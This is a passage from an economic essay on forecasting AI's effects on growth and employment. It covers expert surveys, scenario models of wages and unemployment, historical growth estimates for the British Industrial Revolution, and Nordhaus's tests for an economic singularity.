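The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts invited completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and less often cited than those invited, and only two of the 69 came from the group recruited for being well known. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, which made little difference. People willing to spend a working day on such a survey may also be unusually interested in AI, and weighting can't correct for that.

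The scenarios covered research, programming, creative work and robots:

- In the **slow** scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the **moderate** scenario, it can do almost all five-day software jobs, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the **rapid** scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

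A capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios described what AI could do, and respondents had to judge how much of that capability people would use.

Each cell below gives figures for slow, moderate and rapid progress, in that order. The probabilities are averages and the other figures are medians. Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in early 2025.

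| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (%) | 39 / 47 / 14 | 38 / 46 / 16 | 45 / 42 / 13 | 41 / 41 / 18 |
| Yearly growth, 2025–29 (%) | 2.0 / 2.6 / 3.3 | 2.3 / 3.0 / 3.7 | 2.2 / 2.6 / 3.7 | 2.0 / 2.7 / 3.5 |
| Yearly growth, 2045–49 (%) | 2.0 / 2.8 / 3.5 | 2.6 / 4.0 / 5.3 | 2.2 / 2.6 / 4.0 | 2.2 / 3.0 / 4.5 |
| Participation, early 2030 (%) | 61.5 / 60.7 / 59.3 | 62.0 / 61.1 / 60.0 | 62.1 / 61.0 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 61.7 / 60.2 |
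| Participation, early 2050 (%) | 59.2 / 57.0 / 55.0 | 59.7 / 59.0 / 54.0 | 59.1 / 58.0 / 54.6 | 60.0 / 60.0 / 58.0 |

The groups gave the scenarios similar probabilities. They differed more about growth in the late 2040s in the rapid-progress scenario, where the median forecast was 3.5% for economists and 5.3% for AI experts. About a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more in that scenario, and another quarter expected 3.1% or less. Every group's median was far below the 30% that Davidson calls explosive.

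The employment forecasts are more dramatic than the growth forecasts. The economists expected labour force participation in 2050 to be 4.2 percentage points lower after rapid progress than after slow progress, which Karger and colleagues translate into about 10 million fewer people in the labour force. But the economists expected an unemployment rate of only 6%, since people who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed. The AI experts expected 8%.

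### The economists' reasons

The economists' most common reason was that they expected AI to spread slowly and unevenly, like electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, climate change, an ageing population, falling immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. For the rapid scenario, some added that mass departures from the workforce or social unrest could reduce output. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that several economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy had ever sustained it.

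These reasons explain the forecasts for 2030 better than those for 2050. If AI surpassed people at most work in 2030 and took 20 years to spread, the economy should grow unusually fast during those years. An ageing population should also matter less when robots can work in any factory. Double-digit growth has no precedent, which is a good reason for doubt in general, but the rapid scenario has no precedent either.

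Some respondents may not have taken the scenario literally. Those who departed from its description mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, which would make modest growth more plausible. Karger and colleagues also suspect that people stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed them prominently. Economists did allow for some surprises, with median 10th and 90th percentiles of 1% and 7% for growth in the late 2040s after rapid progress.

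### How much of the disagreement is about AI

Karger and colleagues broke down the total variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 by source. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress accounted for only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. They conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it will arrive.

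The 0.3% is so small partly because these economists expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one point, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% raises the overall growth forecast by 0.13 points. If they had expected it to add ten points, the same difference in probability would have raised the forecast by 1.3 points.

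The rapid scenario also has no upper limit. It covers both the superintelligence of *AI 2027* and AI that is slightly better than people at most tasks, so some disagreement about capability may look like disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is limited, because the respondents' written explanations suggest that most understood the scenarios similarly.

The probabilities look too cautious, at least for software and other computer work. In the slow scenario, AI does half of day-long freelance software jobs in 2030, but by November 2026 the best agent had already reached 41% on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. Correcting the probabilities would barely change the economists' growth forecast, however. Their forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by the probabilities they gave, average about 2.5%, the same as their median overall forecast. If they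 had been certain of rapid progress, the figure would be 3.3%.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers, provides a rough test of this. In February 2026 it included a shorter version of the same questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but forecast the same 2.5% growth to 2030. The two surveys had different respondents, so the comparison can't show that anyone changed their mind. The panel's computer scientists expected 5% growth to 2030 if progress was rapid, while its economists expected 3%.

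### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's data appeared earlier, joined this panel in August 2025. In October 2026, he compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard maths problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
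| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | passed in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | about 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |
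| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | no (most forecasters) | no |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were too low, even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for a result such as solving a Millennium Prize problem was 2054. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

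Most forecasters were therefore right about the economy despite being wrong about the indicators, which is evidence against a tight link between the two. A score of 94% on FrontierMath came without a visible jump in output. Forecasts also seem to have missed by less on measures closer to the economy. Going by Todd's forecasts, FrontierMath scores arrived more than three years early, while revenue was about five months ahead of the superforecasters.

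Normal output and employment in October 2026 are only weak evidence that large economic effects will never come, because almost every theory predicted them. Even *AI 2027* places the economic changes later. Suppose a believer in rapid transformation had given a 90% chance to normal output and employment by this date, and a sceptic had given 98%. The normal figures then favour the sceptic by a ratio of 98 to 90, which should barely change anyone's view.

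The choice of questions also limits what can be concluded from the score. Todd mostly scored questions that he had answered himself, in an article from March 2025 and on the panel. The article's figures informally described what would happen if a trend continued. Many of the questions concern mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so several misses may have the same cause. Questions about robots or the judgement of AI researchers might have produced a different score. The pattern is still hard to dismiss, because forecasters in the 2022 tournament made the same mistake about spending on computing power.

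### From automated tasks to wages and unemployment

Economic figures can look ordinary even at the start of an enormous change. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three paths for the American economy to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. The paths are the same in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

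The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks, each done by workers or by capital, which includes computers. AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of workers. Let m be the share of all workers' tasks that AI can affect, d the share of cases in which people actually use it for those tasks, and a the saving in cost each time, measured as a logarithm. Since workers earn 60% of national income, total factor productivity rises by about

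0.6 × m × d × a

In the "substantial" scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. Output rises by much more, 8.3%, because automated work needs machines. This raises the return on capital, so investment increases until the country has 14% more capital than it would have had without AI.

AI has two opposing effects on wages. It makes production cheaper, which makes everyone's work more valuable. But when AI takes over a task, all the pay for that task goes to the owners of capital, even if the saving is small. If investors supply new capital slowly, its owners keep more of the gain and workers get less.

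In the model, unemployment arises because wages and workers adjust slowly. Firms need fewer cognitive workers, but they would keep most of them if wages fell at once. Wages close only half of the gap to that lower level in a year, so firms lay people off. Those people look for other jobs, but changing occupation, for example from software engineer to electrician, takes time.

The three scenarios combine different assumptions about AI with different assumptions about how disruptive it is. The figures are for the start of 2030.

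| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Workers' tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
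| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. The results differ so much because the main assumptions multiply. Between the modest and extreme scenarios, m rises 2.5-fold, d threefold and a about 2.7-fold, so their product rises 20-fold. Raising just one of them from its modest to its extreme value would produce a fairly similar economy whichever one was raised, but raising all three would transform the economy.

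In the extreme scenario the country is a third richer, but total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI. Nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Growth of 15% would last only while AI kept taking over more work or getting better at it, because in the model each improvement raises the level of output only once.

Comparing the scenarios with the expert survey shows how much growth depends on the use of AI. Growth over 2025–29 averages roughly 3.6% a year in the substantial scenario and 7.6% in the extreme one. The economists surveyed expected 3.3% after rapid progress, although the AI in that scenario is more capable than anything in the model, which leaves out advances in robotics. Their forecast makes sense if they expected firms to use AI very little by 2030. With the extreme scenario's values for m and a, the product of m, a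 and d matches the substantial scenario when d is about 14%. Korinek and colleagues put d at 10% in mid-2026, so the economists' forecast amounts to expecting the use of AI to barely spread even if AI improves enormously.

The public's expectations also depend on how researchers ask about them. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about which tasks AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. They ran each person's answers through the model, and the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with growth of 5.3% in the year to 2030. When the expert survey asked members of the public directly about growth, they forecast an average of 2.4% for 2025–29. The two surveys covered different periods, and AI had improved between them. People may also not have worked out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy,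 or the model may overestimate the growth that those beliefs imply.

Two assumptions shared by all three scenarios matter almost as much as the ones that differ. One is how readily investors supply capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9% lower than without AI if investors supply little capital, and 30% higher if they supply as much as anyone wants at the usual return. The other is how quickly cognitive wages adjust. If they adjust instantly, they end up 42% lower and cognitive unemployment stays at 2.6%. If they hardly adjust, they end up 3% higher and unemployment reaches 24%. Forecasts of mass unemployment from AI therefore depend partly on assumptions about how employers set pay.

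The model also leaves out most of the feedback from AI to AI research. Faster research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030 in the extreme scenario. If AI greatly improved itself, the modellers would have to represent this by choosing a larger value for *a*, so the results can't support or refute the takeoff in *AI 2027*.

### Weak links

The model also assumes that tasks are complements, so output depends most on the tasks that improve least. Economists call this the weak-link argument. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the model (and is not the Ben Jones mentioned earlier), has worked with Chris Tonetti on its consequences.

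Suppose a firm inspects bridges, and each bridge takes an inspector one day on site and one day of writing. Ten inspectors then complete 50 bridges in ten working days. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, they complete about 91. Even if AI makes the writing instant, they complete at most 100, because each bridge still takes a day on site.

An economy is more flexible than this firm, since customers can buy more of what has become cheap. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily they do so. Suppose AI makes some tasks free, and let s be the share of spending that used to go to all the others. For σ below 1, and without any extra capital or labour, output can rise at most by a factor of

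(1/s)^(1/(1−σ))

In the bridge example s is ½ and σ is 0, so the limit is a factor of two. Korinek and colleagues use a σ of 0.5, which would raise the limit to four. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

The same formula gives a rough ceiling on output for the whole economy. In the model, cognitive workers' pay makes up about 37% of national income. With σ at 0.5, making all cognitive work free would multiply output by about 2.6, or around 10% growth a year if spread over a decade. Extra capital would raise the ceiling, but explosive growth would probably require machines to do most physical work too.

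The evidence for σ is thin. The value of 0.5 comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Jones and Tonetti assume a value below 0.5, based on evidence about how easily capital replaces labour in general. Past substitution may also be a poor guide to AI, because AI could let firms redesign products to need less of the scarce work.

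Employers also have a reason to automate the weak links. In the extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive work are a third higher than they would have been, so a robot that could do such work would be worth a third more to an employer. If machines took over everything except tasks that had accounted for 10% of spending, the ceiling at a σ of 0.5 would rise from 2.6-fold to 100-fold. Weak links therefore limit growth for as long as machines can't do some large part of the work, and how long that lasts depends on progress in robotics, which the model doesn't cover.

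## The Industrial Revolution in the growth statistics

Weak links can keep total growth ordinary while part of an economy changes very quickly. Something like this happened in Britain between about 1760 and 1830, the early decades of the Industrial Revolution, to which Karnofsky compared transformative AI. Historians still count the revolution among the largest changes in human history, but most now think the British economy grew quite slowly during those decades.

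### How the estimates fell

In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole made the first national accounts for the period and found that growth accelerated sharply after about 1785. *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (Berg and Hudson, 1990) reports that Deane and Cole's estimates of annual growth reached about 3% for GDP and 4% for industrial output by the early nineteenth century.

Nick Crafts and Knick Harley, working separately, revised these figures downwards. Harley (1982), in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, concluded that industry had grown about a third more slowly than existing estimates implied. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, reports that Deane and Cole thought output per head had risen by 87% between 1760 and 1831, or about 0.9% a year, whereas Crafts put the rise at 29%, or less than 0.4% a year. Estimates of Britain's output in the mid-nineteenth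 century hardly changed, so the country must have been much richer in 1760 than Deane and Cole had supposed.

Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, later built new annual estimates and compared them with those of Crafts and Harley:

| Growth per year | 1760–80 | 1780–1801 | 1801–30 | 1830–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP (Crafts and Harley) | 0.64% | 1.38% | 1.90% | – |
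| GDP (Broadberry and van Leeuwen) | 0.81% | 1.54% | 1.69% | 2.40% |
| Industry (Crafts and Harley) | 1.29% | 1.96% | 2.78% | 3.06% |
| Industry (Broadberry and van Leeuwen) | 1.00% | 2.18% | 2.59% | 3.01% |
| GDP per head (Broadberry and van Leeuwen) | 0.19% | 0.56% | 0.25% | 1.22% |

Economic growth sped up, but the population was also growing fast, so output per head rose by at most about half a percent a year until 1830.

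The close agreement on industry is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Broadberry and van Leeuwen used many of the same industrial series and similar weights. Their farming estimates are a more independent check because they come from farm accounts and probate inventories (lists of what people owned when they died).

### The weight given to cotton

Cotton and iron grew much faster than other industries, so the measured growth of total industrial output depends on their weights. In 1955 Walther Hoffmann published an index of industrial production based on industries that made up only 56% of industrial output. He scaled up all their weights to cover the missing industries, which nearly doubled the weights of cotton and iron. Crafts and Harley scaled up only the weights of the industries other than cotton and iron, assuming that the missing industries had grown at more ordinary rates.

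Suppose cotton and iron make up 10% of industry and grow by 6% a year, while everything else grows by 1%. Industry as a whole then grows by

0.10 × 6% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.5%

Hoffmann's method would raise the 10% to about 18% and give growth of 1.9%.

Falling prices can also distort measured growth. Harley (2019), in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*, estimates that the relative price of a standard piece of cotton cloth fell to about a fifth of its early-1780s level by the late 1820s. If output rises tenfold while the price falls to a fifth, the value of the output only doubles, but an index that keeps the old prices records a tenfold rise. Harley had found this fault in Deane and Cole's textile index, which used weights from 1801. By 1841 cotton seemed to make up three-quarters of the index, though its actual share of value added was only about 40%. Valuing today's AI output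 at the prices of a few years ago would exaggerate its growth in the same way.

Cheap cotton also raised British incomes less than the industry's growth suggests. Harley argues that competition among British firms kept lowering the price of cloth, so most of the gain from exports went to foreign customers.

### What national averages leave out

In a 1992 paper in the Economic History Review, Berg and Hudson criticized both the new figures and how historians used them. Estimates of employment in each industry relied on burial records, which contain little information about the jobs of women and children. For large groups such as industry and farming, the margin of error could be as high as 60%. The output series left out food processing, metal wares, chemicals and engineering, among others, and small firms that kept few records could have accounted for much of the growth.

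Their more important objection was that even perfect national accounts could not show whether a transformation had occurred. For example, the wool industry's output rose by 150% over the eighteenth century, which is less than 1% a year and could have come from more people working in the old way. But Yorkshire's share of the industry rose from about 20% to about 60%. If national output was 100 at the start and 250 at the end, Yorkshire's output rose from about 20 to 150, or 7.5 times its starting level, while the rest of the country's rose from 80 to 100. Yorkshire's manufacturers needed new products, new ways of organising work and new sources of credit to grow that much.

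Employers also hired women and children in large numbers because their labour was cheap and, in the employers' view, easier to discipline. Some machines were built for children, and the horizontal wheel of the original spinning jenny best suited nine- to twelve-year-olds. Berg and Hudson think that the role of women and children in manufacturing for the market probably peaked in this period. This change in the workforce could transform family life without raising output per worker.

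New technology and fast growth did not always occur in the same industries either. Berg and Hudson cite the historian Joel Mokyr's point that papermaking grew slowly while it mechanised, whereas coal mining grew at a respectable rate with mostly manual methods. They also argue against Crafts using his own finding that, of seven European countries, only Britain and Hungary had a prolonged rise in the growth rate of industrial output as they industrialised. Germany and Russia plainly industrialised too, so either the figures are poor or an acceleration in national output is a bad test of industrialisation.

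Crafts and Harley (1992), in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution*, defended their estimates but rejected less of the idea of an Industrial Revolution than their critics had feared. They agreed that British growth over the century to 1850 was exceptional for its time, and that industrial change had helped to alter social structure, population and saving. But they denied that manufacturing inventions had made the whole economy leap ahead within a generation.

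Later research has mostly supported them on the growth rates. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) reviews this research and again finds a gradual acceleration instead of a "take-off". But this doesn't address Berg and Hudson's main point, which would hold even if every growth rate were exact. The two sides disagreed partly about the numbers and partly about what the word "revolution" should mean.

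### Steam

Steam engines are the best-known technology of the period, and Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much they added to productivity. Steam power in Britain grew from about 5,000 horsepower in 1760 to 160,000 in 1830, a 32-fold increase. The contribution from having more engines per worker is roughly

steam's share of national income × growth in steam power per worker

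For 1800–30 this is 0.4% × 3.9%, or less than 0.02 percentage points a year, which would raise output per worker by only about half a percent over thirty years. Cheaper steam power could have added more, but Crafts assumes it added nothing in those years, since a Lancashire textile mill paid about as much per horsepower in 1830 as in 1800.

The table shows Crafts's estimates of what steam added to the annual growth of output per worker, in percentage points:

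| | 1760–1800 | 1800–30 | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary engines | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Railways | – | – | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Total | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) puts the main effect about a hundred years later, and the working paper version puts it about 80 years later. Watt's engine ran at low pressure and needed 12.5 pounds of coal for work that a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century could do with five. Until high-pressure engines became practical, water power was often the better choice, and steam did not match it in total horsepower until 1830.

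These estimates leave out indirect effects, such as any advantage firms gained by moving closer together. Crafts thinks such effects were negligible before 1850 and probably larger afterwards, which would make the delay even clearer. Steam was only one of many new technologies, and in a separate article Crafts (2004) attributes the whole acceleration in output per worker to technological change, including the investment needed to put new technology to use.

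For 60 years after Watt's patent, horsepower was a better guide to the importance of steam than steam's effect on productivity. Someone who extended the horsepower trend in 1830 would have been right that steam would matter a great deal, but would have had little basis for saying when, because that depended on boilers that engineers hadn't yet learned to make.

### When people left farming

Newer evidence places much of the shift from farming to industry before the Industrial Revolution, although historians used to assume that most of it happened during that period. Campop (2025), a Cambridge research group on the history of population, estimates that the share of men in England and Wales who worked in manufacturing and related trades rose from just under 17% in 1381 to 30% in 1601 and 43% in 1701. Shaw-Taylor (2024), in *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?*,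 puts farming's share at about 47% at the start of the eighteenth century. By Wrigley's figures, it was still about 40% in 1800, compared with 65% to 80% in most of continental Europe.

For the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, these estimates depend mainly on wills and probate inventories, which heavily over-represent richer people. The Economic History Society's *The occupational structure of Britain c.1379-1911* describes Sebastian Keibek's method of correcting for this. Farming's share fell steadily from 1601, except between about 1730 and 1801, a period that includes the decades when Watt and the inventors of the cotton machines did their best-known work. But the estimates cover only men, so they omit the women and children whom Berg and Hudson consider so important.

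The new dates partly undermine the earlier comparison with the information society. That comparison took the move from farms to factories as the sign that Britain had industrialised. In 1701 there were hardly any factories, and men who had left farming mostly worked by hand, at home or in small workshops. A count of occupations would therefore place the transformation in the seventeenth century, before most of the machines people associate with it.

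The new figures also raise estimates of industrial productivity growth. If industry already employed so many people in the mid-eighteenth century, fewer workers joined it later, so more of its growth in output must have come from higher output per worker. Crafts (2014), in *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, accepts that industrial productivity grew faster than he and others had thought in the 1980s, though more slowly than earlier writers had claimed.

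Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, find no trend growth in output per person before the 1660s and two marked accelerations after that, one before the Industrial Revolution and one after it. This makes it even harder to find a single date when growth accelerated.

### Slow growth and a transformation in progress

The British case shows that an economy can be transforming while its total growth is still slow. Wrigley repeats a calculation by Mokyr that explains why. If a modern sector makes up 10% of an economy and grows by 4% a year, while the other 90% grows by 1%, total growth is 1.3%. The modern sector takes about 74 years to become as large as the rest, and even then total growth is only 2.5%.

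Growth rose slowly at the start of the Industrial Revolution, so ordinary GDP growth today doesn't prove that AI isn't transforming the economy. This precedent gives less support to forecasts of a transformation within a few years, because a sector growing fast enough for that would soon raise total growth. Suppose AI makes up 0.1% of the world economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total growth starts at 3.1% and reaches 5.6% after five years, and AI overtakes the rest of the economy in the eleventh year. If growth were still ordinary after ten years, forecasters could not defend this scenario by citing the slow start of the Industrial Revolution.

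People would also see slow growth if no transformation were coming, and the Netherlands is the best comparison. By the 1670s, only about 40% of Dutch workers farmed, the same share as among English men in 1800. In 1700, 34% of the Dutch lived in towns of at least 5,000 people, compared with 27.5% of the English a century later. The Dutch had free markets, productive farms and a cheap fuel, peat. Then their economy stalled, and the urban share fell to 29.5% by 1800. An observer in 1780 who knew these figures would have had good reason to expect England to stall as well.

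Adam Smith thought that a country's soil, climate and location limited how much wealth it could acquire, and that Holland was already close to its limit. Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo also expected growth to end, because the supply of land was limited.

### What people at the time could have known

Historians who call the period a transformation combine many kinds of evidence, including new machines, the growth of towns, the use of coal and the survival of a much larger population. These sources are more independent of one another than the overlapping counts used to argue for an information society. A will, a coal record and a patent can all be wrong, but probably not for the same reason. The sources point to different dates. Occupations changed most in the seventeenth century, the famous inventions came mainly in the eighteenth, and output per head rose fastest after 1830. But they support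 the broader conclusion that by the later nineteenth century Britain had become a very different kind of society from what it was in 1600.

Some of the most important evidence came only with time. In the early nineteenth century, England's population was growing fast enough to double in just over 40 years. In earlier centuries, such growth would have been expected to make people much poorer, but output per head kept rising slowly. Wrigley therefore sees the key feature of the Industrial Revolution less as faster growth than as growth that lasted, which nobody could have observed in 1800. If Britain's growth had stalled in 1850, historians might now describe its machines and towns as products of a temporary boom, like the Dutch golden age.

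People at the time noticed that manufacturing was changing. Berg and Hudson quote the magistrate and statistician Patrick Colquhoun, who wrote in 1806 that its rapid progress "exceeds all credibility". The mill owner Robert Owen thought in 1820 that Britain's productive power had increased enormously, but admitted that nobody could measure the increase accurately "for want of proper data". Both were right about the industries they had in mind, but Colquhoun singled out steam engines and the woollen and cotton trades. Anyone who judged the whole economy by such industries would have made the same mistake Hoffmann made in his index.

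Ordinary experience was also an unreliable guide to growth. According to Economics Observatory, productivity growth took off from about 1820, when people were living through a post-war slump, poverty and unrest. By the Great Exhibition of 1851, well-informed observers agreed that Britain had the most productive economy in the world, but John Stuart Mill, the leading economist of the day, still worried that the limited supply of land would hold back manufacturing as well as farming.

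Someone in 1800 could have known that several industries were changing remarkably fast, but not that the change would spread and last. Better statistics would have helped them measure the change, but not determine whether it would continue. Growth statistics have the same limit today, even though economists can now measure growth within months, whereas historians were still revising Britain's growth rates for that period two centuries later.

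A theory of what was holding growth back might have helped more. Wrigley argues that the limit was energy, because food for people and draught animals, and the wood that supplied most heat, all took land to grow. He estimates that plants across the United Kingdom could have captured energy equivalent to at most 40 million tons of coal a year. By the early decades of the nineteenth century, British mines were producing over 20 million tons a year. Someone who understood the limit and knew the coal figures could have seen that it was easing. But coal at first replaced only wood, as a source of heat, and replacing muscle required efficient steam engines, so even that person could not have predicted when growth would accelerate.

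## Nordhaus's tests for an economic transformation

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel Prize-winning economist William Nordhaus considered the idea that better computers and AI could make economic growth rise without limit, and worked out what ordinary statistics should show beforehand. He put the start of this "Singularity" at the point when growth passes 20% a year. After applying his tests to American data, he concluded that it was probably a century or more away.

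### Why the ease of replacing labour matters

Nordhaus divides the economy's inputs into labour, which grows slowly or not at all, and capital, which includes computers and software and keeps getting better. "Effective capital" counts quality as well as quantity, so a computer that is twice as powerful counts as two. Growth is then

growth of output = α × growth of effective capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

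where α is capital's share of national income. If labour is constant and effective capital grows by 10% a year, an α of 40% gives growth of 4%.

What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ. (In the weak-link argument, σ measured substitution between tasks.) Suppose the cost of machine work halves. If firms respond by using more than twice as much of it relative to labour, they spend more on machines relative to wages, and α rises. This happens when σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, they use less than twice as much, and α falls. In general,

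α / (1 − α) is proportional to (effective capital / labour)^((σ − 1)/σ)

The table starts with a capital share of 40% and keeps labour constant, with effective capital growing by 10% a year.

| Effective capital | Capital's share, σ = 0.8 | Growth, σ = 0.8 | Capital's share, σ = 1.25 | Growth, σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 40% | 4.0% | 40% | 4.0% |
| 10 times as much | 27% | 2.7% | 51% | 5.1% |
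| 100 times as much | 17% | 1.7% | 63% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 times as much | 11% | 1.1% | 73% | 7.3% |

The real difference would be larger, because the economy also produces machines. When σ is above 1, faster growth leads to more machines, which raise growth further, but when σ is below 1, the fixed supply of labour limits growth.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, a σ of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years even though, as Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes, the rate of innovation never changes. Workers end up with almost none of the national income, but output becomes so large that their wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80.

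### The tests and their first results

Nordhaus had circulated drafts since 2015, and the results below use American data up to about that year.

| What the model predicts | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital can readily replace labour (σ above 1) | Unclear |
| Productivity growth rises | No. Total factor productivity grew by 1.0% a year in 2000–14, far below its rate in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
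| The capital stock grows ever faster relative to output | No. The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital, such as computers and software, makes up more of all capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Productivity speeds up outside the information industries | No |

The last test checks the official statistics. If they missed improvements in computers and software, firms using those products would still seem to produce more from the same inputs.

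Nordhaus extended the trends for the two predictions that held. In his simulation, growth passes 20% at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80%. At the rate since 2000, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to reach 80% of the capital stock.

The value of σ matters most and is the hardest to establish. Published estimates ranged from 0.7 to about 1.25. In Nordhaus's own data for 1948–2014, σ was 1.08 if he assumed that technology had favoured neither input, and 0.66 if he allowed for a steady trend in favour of one of them. The same data therefore fit both an economy in which firms easily replace workers with machines and one in which they don't, and only the first can have runaway growth in his model.

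Nordhaus also looked at what consumers buy. If people spent a growing share of their money on whatever was getting cheaper fastest, rapidly improving industries would come to dominate the economy. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, the opposite was slightly more common, which slowed growth in consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even if spending had shifted toward those industries, growth would not have been unlimited, because total consumption can't grow faster than its fastest-growing category.

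### Productivity and the labour share in late 2026

American output per hour has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, but it is not accelerating. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) reports growth of 3.2% in 2024, 2.3% in 2025, and 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The 3.6% in the headline of the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) is a single quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate.

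AI may explain part of the improvement in productivity, but it can't easily explain how it began. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* shows that productivity picked up after 2023, before the jump in AI-related investment. This timing fits Syverson's doubts about the cause. The figures also keep changing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for six quarters but left output unchanged, which helped raise average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%.

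Capital's share has risen faster than in Nordhaus's data. The Tribune reports that labour received 53.0% of output in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. UA.News' *Labor’s share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* (2026) had reported a lower figure for the second quarter, which the Bureau must since have revised upwards. On a broader measure, Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* puts workers' pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income, which is all the income earned in producing GDP.

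Updating Nordhaus's extrapolation with recent data gives an earlier date for capital's share to reach 80%, though still within his margin of error. According to CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* (2026), labour's share fell from 57.7% in early 2020 to 54.1% in early 2026, or 0.6 percentage points a year. At that rate, starting from the latest figure of 53.0%, capital's share would reach 80% in the early 2080s, compared with his central date of 2100.

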